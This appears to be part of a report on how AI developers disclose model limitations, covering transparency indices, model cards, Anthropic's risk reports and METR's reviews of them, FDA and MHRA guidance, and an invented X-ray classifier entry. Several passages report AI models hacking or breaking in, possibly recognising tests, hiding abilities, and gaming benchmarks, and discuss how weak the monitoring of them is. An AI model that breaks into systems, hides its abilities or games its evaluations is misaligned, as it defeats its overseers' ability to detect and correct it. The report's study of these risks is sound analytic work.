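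Under SB 53, developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Readers can then distinguish information the developer has withheld from information it may not have. Developers must also keep the full version for five years.

### What studies of disclosure have counted

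*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an annual comparison of companies that develop general-purpose models. Researchers scored 13 companies on a list of 100 facts, giving one point for each fact a company discloses. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney lowest, with 14 each.

The researchers also changed the indicators and added companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The differences between companies within 2025 are more informative. Developers of open models, companies that sell mainly to other businesses, companies that prepared their own transparency reports and signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all scored above average. Five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle.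 The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

Companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but were less open about how they ran them, whether outsiders took part, and how much the test material overlapped with the training data. If a model saw the test questions in training, it may have memorised the answers, and its test score would then overstate how well it handles new questions. The Index counts disclosures, so even a score of 95 does not mean that a developer has found its model's weaknesses.

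*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that developers often left the limitations section empty. Of the filled-in sections, 30.1% mentioned limits of the data, 27.2% mentioned limits of the model, and 11.6% contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production". In the top 100 cards, the share with disclaimers was 89.2%. Such a disclaimer warns against relying on the model but doesn't identify any inputs on which it fails.

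These percentages probably overstate how often cards give specific limits, because the researchers counted which topics a card mentioned. A sentence such as "the model may reflect biases in its training data" mentions a limit of the data, but a reader cannot test it or act on it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how thoroughly a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards covered their topics. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% named unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

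An earlier assessment, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), checked documentation against 22 questions based on the original model card proposal. Only four were covered in more than half of the documents: the model's type, its date and version, its intended uses, and the population it was meant for. A developer knows all of these without testing the model. The results are consistent with the later counts, and together they suggest that developers mostly document what is easy to state. None of these figures measures how often a card names a condition as specific as a scanner type.

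### Unknown, withheld or never examined

A limitation may be missing from a document because the developer does not know about it, knows about it but keeps it private, or because nobody looked for it. Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives examples of facts that the developer does not know. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that their developer did not intend) that it has failed to notice. It then lists ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes or recognise tests more often, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they become larger. Some misalignment might also appear only in situations the company did not test. No disclosure law can make Anthropic publish how often its models recognise tests without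 showing it, because the company has no reliable way to measure this. Better methods might eventually make this measurable.

Developers sometimes withhold facts they know, as Anthropic did with evidence about its research speed. The company gave METR internal data to estimate how much AI accelerates Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

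A British House of Commons committee asked about these redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Her explanation did not mention the difficulty of interpreting neural networks.

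METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would have let more people work on that problem, though it would not have resolved the uncertainty immediately.

Some facts are missing because nobody examined the available evidence. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company could find the incident by searching more of its own records, without any advance in interpretability or change in disclosure policy.

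Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer failed to check for a problem or chose not to report what it found. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes a model card in which a company says it tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. The card does not specify which data were left out or describe any fairness audit, so readers cannot tell whether the company did one. The company's claim offers little reassurance, because a network can infer a trait from other inputs, as the hip X-ray models did.

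### METR's review of the August risk report

On 20 October, METR published a separate review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends.

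They were much more critical of the report's evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a low estimate less reassuring.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have reached the right overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. This is direct evidence that withholding facts can change how a careful reader judges a system's limits, although one case does not show how often this happens.

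Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without independently examining the models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

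METR reached similar verdicts on another part of Anthropic's risk reports, which covers the risk that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

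An argument that relies on models' limited ability also stops working as the models improve. The October conclusion applies to the models Anthropic had in July, and the company has since released two new versions of Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that misalignment risk was still low for version 5.2.

### The dispute over thin disclosure

Developers can reasonably object to demands for causes, because a company can't publish the reasons for a failure that nobody understands. Pressure to give reasons may also lead it to offer some that the evidence doesn't support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter to the US Congress in which Anthropic attributed hacking by its models to a misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that claim. It would have been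 more accurate to admit that the cause was uncertain.

A second defence is that companies may disclose less if critics treat every admission as a scandal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin with a list of things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, including its extensive reports and model documents. Some of these disclosures are unflattering. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, has headings for considerable grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, training on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Publishing such mistakes exposes a company to criticism that a competitor can avoid by staying silent.

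Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same scientific uncertainty. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also don't usually make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. In her view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis is secret.

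Cotra has the better argument about measurements. A developer doesn't need to understand a network to publish its accuracy on each group of inputs, the number of tests behind each figure, and the conditions it didn't test. These facts matter more when a system is opaque, because a buyer who can't learn its weaknesses from its weights depends on test results. A developer that can't explain a failure has good reason to omit the cause, but should still report the failure rate if it is known.

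Confidentiality is a separate defence, and sometimes a good one. Details of a biological test could help someone cause harm, and training methods could help a competitor advance faster. But confidentiality justifies withholding only the sensitive details. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, but they knew which conclusions depended on it.

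## How to state limits whose causes are unknown

Developers often know that a model fails under some condition without knowing why. They can still report the failure truthfully if they keep what they measured separate from what they suspect, and say which conditions they never tested.

### Four grades of claim

Claims about a model's limits fall into four grades, each of which needs different evidence. The examples come from an invented X-ray classifier.

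| Grade | What the developer needs | Truthful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure | A failure rate on a named slice, reproduced on new inputs | "The model missed 45 of 150 pneumonias on portable films, and 28 of 100 in a second set." |
| Confirmed cause | A counterfactual test that changes one input factor | "Adding a metal tag changed the answer on 24 of 200 films." |
| Suspected cause | A heatmap, a correlation or the model's own explanation | "Low contrast may explain the misses. The developer has not tested this." |
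| Untested condition | A record of what the tests covered | "The tests included no children." |

Developers can document an observed failure without knowing its cause. They do need to confirm it on a second set of inputs, because a search through many subsets of the data will turn up some with poor results by chance.

Calling a cause confirmed means only that it can change the model's answer. The tag test shows this for the tag, but it doesn't show that the tag explains the misses on portable films. For the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, the metal token would remain a suspected cause, because they never established which mark of origin the network used.

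Untested conditions are the easiest to report because they require no experiment, but no list of them can be complete, as the inverted colours in the Mount Sinai films showed. It is safer to list the conditions the tests covered and tell readers to treat all others as untested.

### A tested range in place of a cause

Engineers who build self-driving cars already work this way by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself safely. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), these conditions usually include the surroundings, the geographic area and the time or situation. For example, an ODD might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow.

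The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) has spread to aviation. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly safely. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an ODD for a system that detects objects such as drones. Experts wrote scenarios that specify environmental conditions, moving objects (including birds), fixed scenery, and details such as the sun's position.

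An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work, so a limitation statement also needs to give the range of conditions they tested. A developer might intend an X-ray classifier for all adults but have tested it on images from only two makes of scanner.

Knowing the cause of a limit helps developers predict failures in places nobody has tested. A developer who knows that a model relies on a hospital's tag can expect trouble at hospitals without one. A tested range does not help with this, but it remains true even if every theory about the cause is wrong. Users can also check whether an input falls within the range. For example, X-ray files normally record the make of the scanner, so software can refuse films from unlisted makes.

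The range of inputs a system can handle is hard to define, even when the system has one narrow task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the inputs. They can set limits on weather or speed, but two images taken within those limits may still differ in a way that affects the network's output. For example, a range defined only by scanner and patient age includes X-rays of collapsed lungs both with and without chest tubes.

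The comparison fails for a general-purpose language model because users can type anything, in any language and with any instructions. Almost every real conversation would fall outside a list of tested conditions. The developer can report failure rates for a sample of real use, as OpenAI did with replayed conversations, but these averages don't show the conditions under which the model stops being reliable.

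A company that builds one product on such a model can describe its limits more specifically. If the product only summarises hospital discharge notes, the company can list the types, languages and lengths of notes it tested. However, the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that devices based on language models may begin to do things beyond their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails. The report covers a trial of seven products that the UK's medical-device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), ran until March 2026. One product turns speech into clinical notes, and the MHRA wanted to establish when such a tool starts to influence clinical decisions.

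### A sample entry

The following entry and all its figures are invented. It describes a classifier that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every X-ray, so if the classifier misses a pneumonia, the reading is delayed.

**Pneumonia classifier, version 2.1 (invented example)**

**Intended use:** frontal chest X-rays of adults, with the cut-off fixed at 0.30.

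The tests used 850 films with pneumonia and 4,100 without, one per patient, from three hospitals that supplied no training data. The 95% intervals in brackets cover chance differences between patients but not differences between hospitals.

| Slice | Pneumonias missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanners, maker A | 32 of 400: 8% (6–11%) | 200 of 2,000: 10% (9–11%) |
| Fixed scanners, maker B | 27 of 300: 9% (6–13%) | 165 of 1,500: 11% (10–13%) |
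| Portable scanners, maker A | 45 of 150: 30% (23–38%) | 120 of 600: 20% (17–23%) |
| Patients aged 18 to 29 (also counted above) | 0 of 30: 0% (0–11%) | 24 of 300: 8% (5–12%) |

The observed failure is that the model misses about three in ten pneumonias on portable films. On a second set of portable films, it missed 28 of 100.

The developer has confirmed that a round metal tag causes some of the model's false alarms. One training hospital, which had many pneumonia patients, marks its films with this tag. Heatmaps led the developer to suspect that the model used the tag, so the developer pasted it onto 200 healthy films that the model had not flagged. The model then flagged 24 of them, compared with 2 when a grey patch of the same size was pasted in the same place. Hospitals with a similar tag should expect extra false alarms.

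Low contrast is the suspected cause of the misses on portable films, but the developer has not tested this. The round tag cannot explain the difference between scanners, because none of the test films had it.

**Not tested:** portable scanners from maker B, all scanners from other makers, patients under 18, and films with inverted colours.

**This entry is void if:**

- the developer retrains the model or changes the cut-off;
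- the hospital changes its scanners or their image-processing software;
- the model misses 10 or more of the hospital's first 50 confirmed pneumonias on fixed scanners.

The last condition lets the hospital check the miss rate itself. If the rate is 9%, the model will miss 10 or more of 50 cases only about 1% of the time. If the rate at this hospital is 30%, that will happen about 96% of the time. The check works because radiologists read every film, including the unflagged ones, where the misses are.

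A vaguer entry for the same model might read: "The model detects 88% of pneumonias. Performance may vary with equipment and patient population. Clinicians should use their professional judgement." Every sentence is true, and 88% is the average for the 850 films.

| The hospital's situation | What it can decide from the detailed entry | What it can decide from the vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care uses portable scanners from maker A | Leave these films out of the queue system and read them promptly | Nothing specific; 88% looks acceptable |
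| The hospital owns scanners from maker C | Run a local test before relying on the model | Nothing specific |
| Its films carry a round metal tag | Expect more false alarms, and test whether covering the tag helps | It has no reason to think about the tag |
| The developer releases version 2.2 | Wait for a new entry | It may assume that 88% still applies |

Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia cases a year, 700 on maker A's fixed scanners and 300 on its portable ones. The detailed entry predicts 56 misses on the fixed scanners and 90 on the portable ones, for a total of 146. The vague entry implies 120 misses and doesn't show that the hospital could avoid most of them by treating the portable scanners differently. The hospital can make that change without knowing whether low contrast is the real cause.

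### What medical-device regulators recommend

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that asks for much of what the sample entry contains. It says labels should describe all known limitations, including those too mild for a formal warning, such as training data that included few patients with a particular form of a disease. Developers should report performance for different patient groups, sites and types of equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. The guidance also warns about shortcuts specific to a scanner or site.

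The guidance includes an invented example of a program that screens heart recordings (ECGs) for "Disease X". The developer tested the program on 25,000 patients from five health systems, using four ECG devices. The program detected 84% of cases overall and between 83.6% and 85.4% on each device. The example describes the range tested without explaining which parts of the recording drive the output. The software also enforces part of that range by showing an error message when a recording fails its quality checks.

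The example has two weaknesses that a real developer should avoid. The model card gives only overall results, while the breakdown by device and site appears elsewhere in the public summary. The tests excluded patients with pacemakers, but the statement of intended use doesn't mention them, so a doctor would have to infer from the exclusion criteria that nobody has tested the program on those patients.

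Without confidence intervals, small groups look as well tested as large ones. The summary gives a detection rate of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people. If 20% of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, this rate is based on 15 patients, and its 95% interval would run from about 59% to 95%. The card's only caution about a small group is about people under 40, about 500 of whom had the disease by the same calculation. The FDA left the intervals blank because the example is fictitious, and it tells developers to fill them in.

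The guidance would not be binding even when final. In October 2026 the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency is at an earlier stage with medical devices that use generative AI. In August it asked the public how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

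### Retraining and incident reports

The figures no longer apply after a model is retrained, even on the same data, because two training runs can produce models with equal scores but different weaknesses. The old entry is still useful as a list of what to test first. Its observed failures and confirmed causes are only suspicions about the new version until the developer confirms them by repeating the tests.

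American regulators allow developers to plan some updates in advance. The FDA's final guidance on such plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the developer has to specify, validate and communicate the changes up front, then carry them out exactly as planned. An authorised plan can get improvements to market faster, but users still need new figures for each version. The MHRA trial led to a recommendation that Britain develop its own guidance.

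A plan also needs a rule for deciding whether a new version is good enough. The MHRA found repeatedly that statistical significance differs from clinical importance. For example, if false alarms rise from 10% to 11% in tests on 20,000 films per version, the rise is statistically significant but may hardly matter to a hospital. If misses rise from 4 to 8 in tests on 50 pneumonias per version, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a real doubling would matter a great deal. The developer should therefore choose the largest acceptable miss rate first, then collect enough films to detect whether a new version exceeds it.

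Incident reports can reveal conditions that nobody listed, but they rarely give a failure rate. Three missed pneumonias on maker C's scanners could be three out of 10 cases or three out of 1,000. The developer should add the reports to the entry at once, with their dates and the version involved, and keep maker C under "not tested" until it has run the model on a proper sample. If the failure recurs in that sample, the developer can list it as an observed failure with a rate.

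The FDA's ECG example describes how this could work. Each hospital first runs the program for a month on some of its patients, or supplies past records for a test. Software then recalculates performance every six months and alerts the hospital and the developer if the result is outside the expected range. Hospitals should report problems within 48 hours, and can read anonymised reports of successes and failures elsewhere. In Britain, MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) suggests strengthening the monitoring of AI tools through existing channels, such as the Yellow Card scheme for reporting safety problems with medicines and devices. The government has since accepted a national commission's recommendations. These could give health professionals better information about AI tools and make it easier to give feedback, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's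 recommendations mean for you* (2026).

### Could detailed limits do harm?

Publishing detailed limits can help attackers. Somebody who knows the exact wording that gets a language model past its safeguards can use it immediately, while most users gain nothing from seeing it. The developer can publish the failure rate and the general type of request, and share the wording only with people who need it to fix or check the problem. The risk of misuse does not justify hiding that the weakness exists. It is also a poor reason to withhold a pneumonia classifier's miss rate on images from portable scanners, since few people would gain from making the classifier miss the disease.

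False reassurance is harder to prevent. A table with intervals looks thorough even though it contains only the slices somebody thought of. The MHRA found that controlled tests don't sufficiently reproduce performance in real use. It also warns that users may check a device's output less carefully as they get used to it being right, so human review may become less reliable over time. The sample entry reduces the risk of false reassurance by listing untested conditions and giving the hospital a check that can prove the entry wrong.

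Silence about a system's limits may also reassure people, so saying less would not avoid the problem. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The researchers had not told participants whether the system was experimental or validated, and they think participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Warnings can also go too far. A blanket warning gives clinicians no way to tell good advice from bad, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, notes that they can do worse by distrusting good advice as well as by trusting bad advice.

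The last objection is that nobody will read the entry. This objection has had political consequences in the United States. A rule finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). In January 2026 the office that certifies this software proposed removing all these "model card" requirements (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*), citing, among other reasons, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). A letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the cards to a nutrition label. The removal was still a proposal in August.

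Studies of readers suggest that format matters:

- *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a long report. On a standard usability scale, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, and compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. People who used the card also did better on the study's tasks.
- *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tried a restructured model card on 23 practitioners, who preferred it. The researchers treat this as descriptive support only.
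- *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* interviewed clinicians, who wanted to know who was in the training data and where the limits of use lie. They found parts of three existing formats helpful, but none of the formats sufficient.

None of these studies tested whether stating a limit stopped clinicians from acting on a wrong output, so the American office is right that the benefit is undemonstrated. But that is a better reason to run such a trial than to remove the information. A purchasing department can also use the entry when it decides which scanners to connect.

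Developers can also give different readers different versions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) generates a plain summary and a detailed research view from the same records. Where the research view lists missing test settings, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Software can also enforce some limits directly, for example by refusing films from untested scanners, as the ECG program refuses poor recordings. Those limits then apply even if nobody has opened the document.
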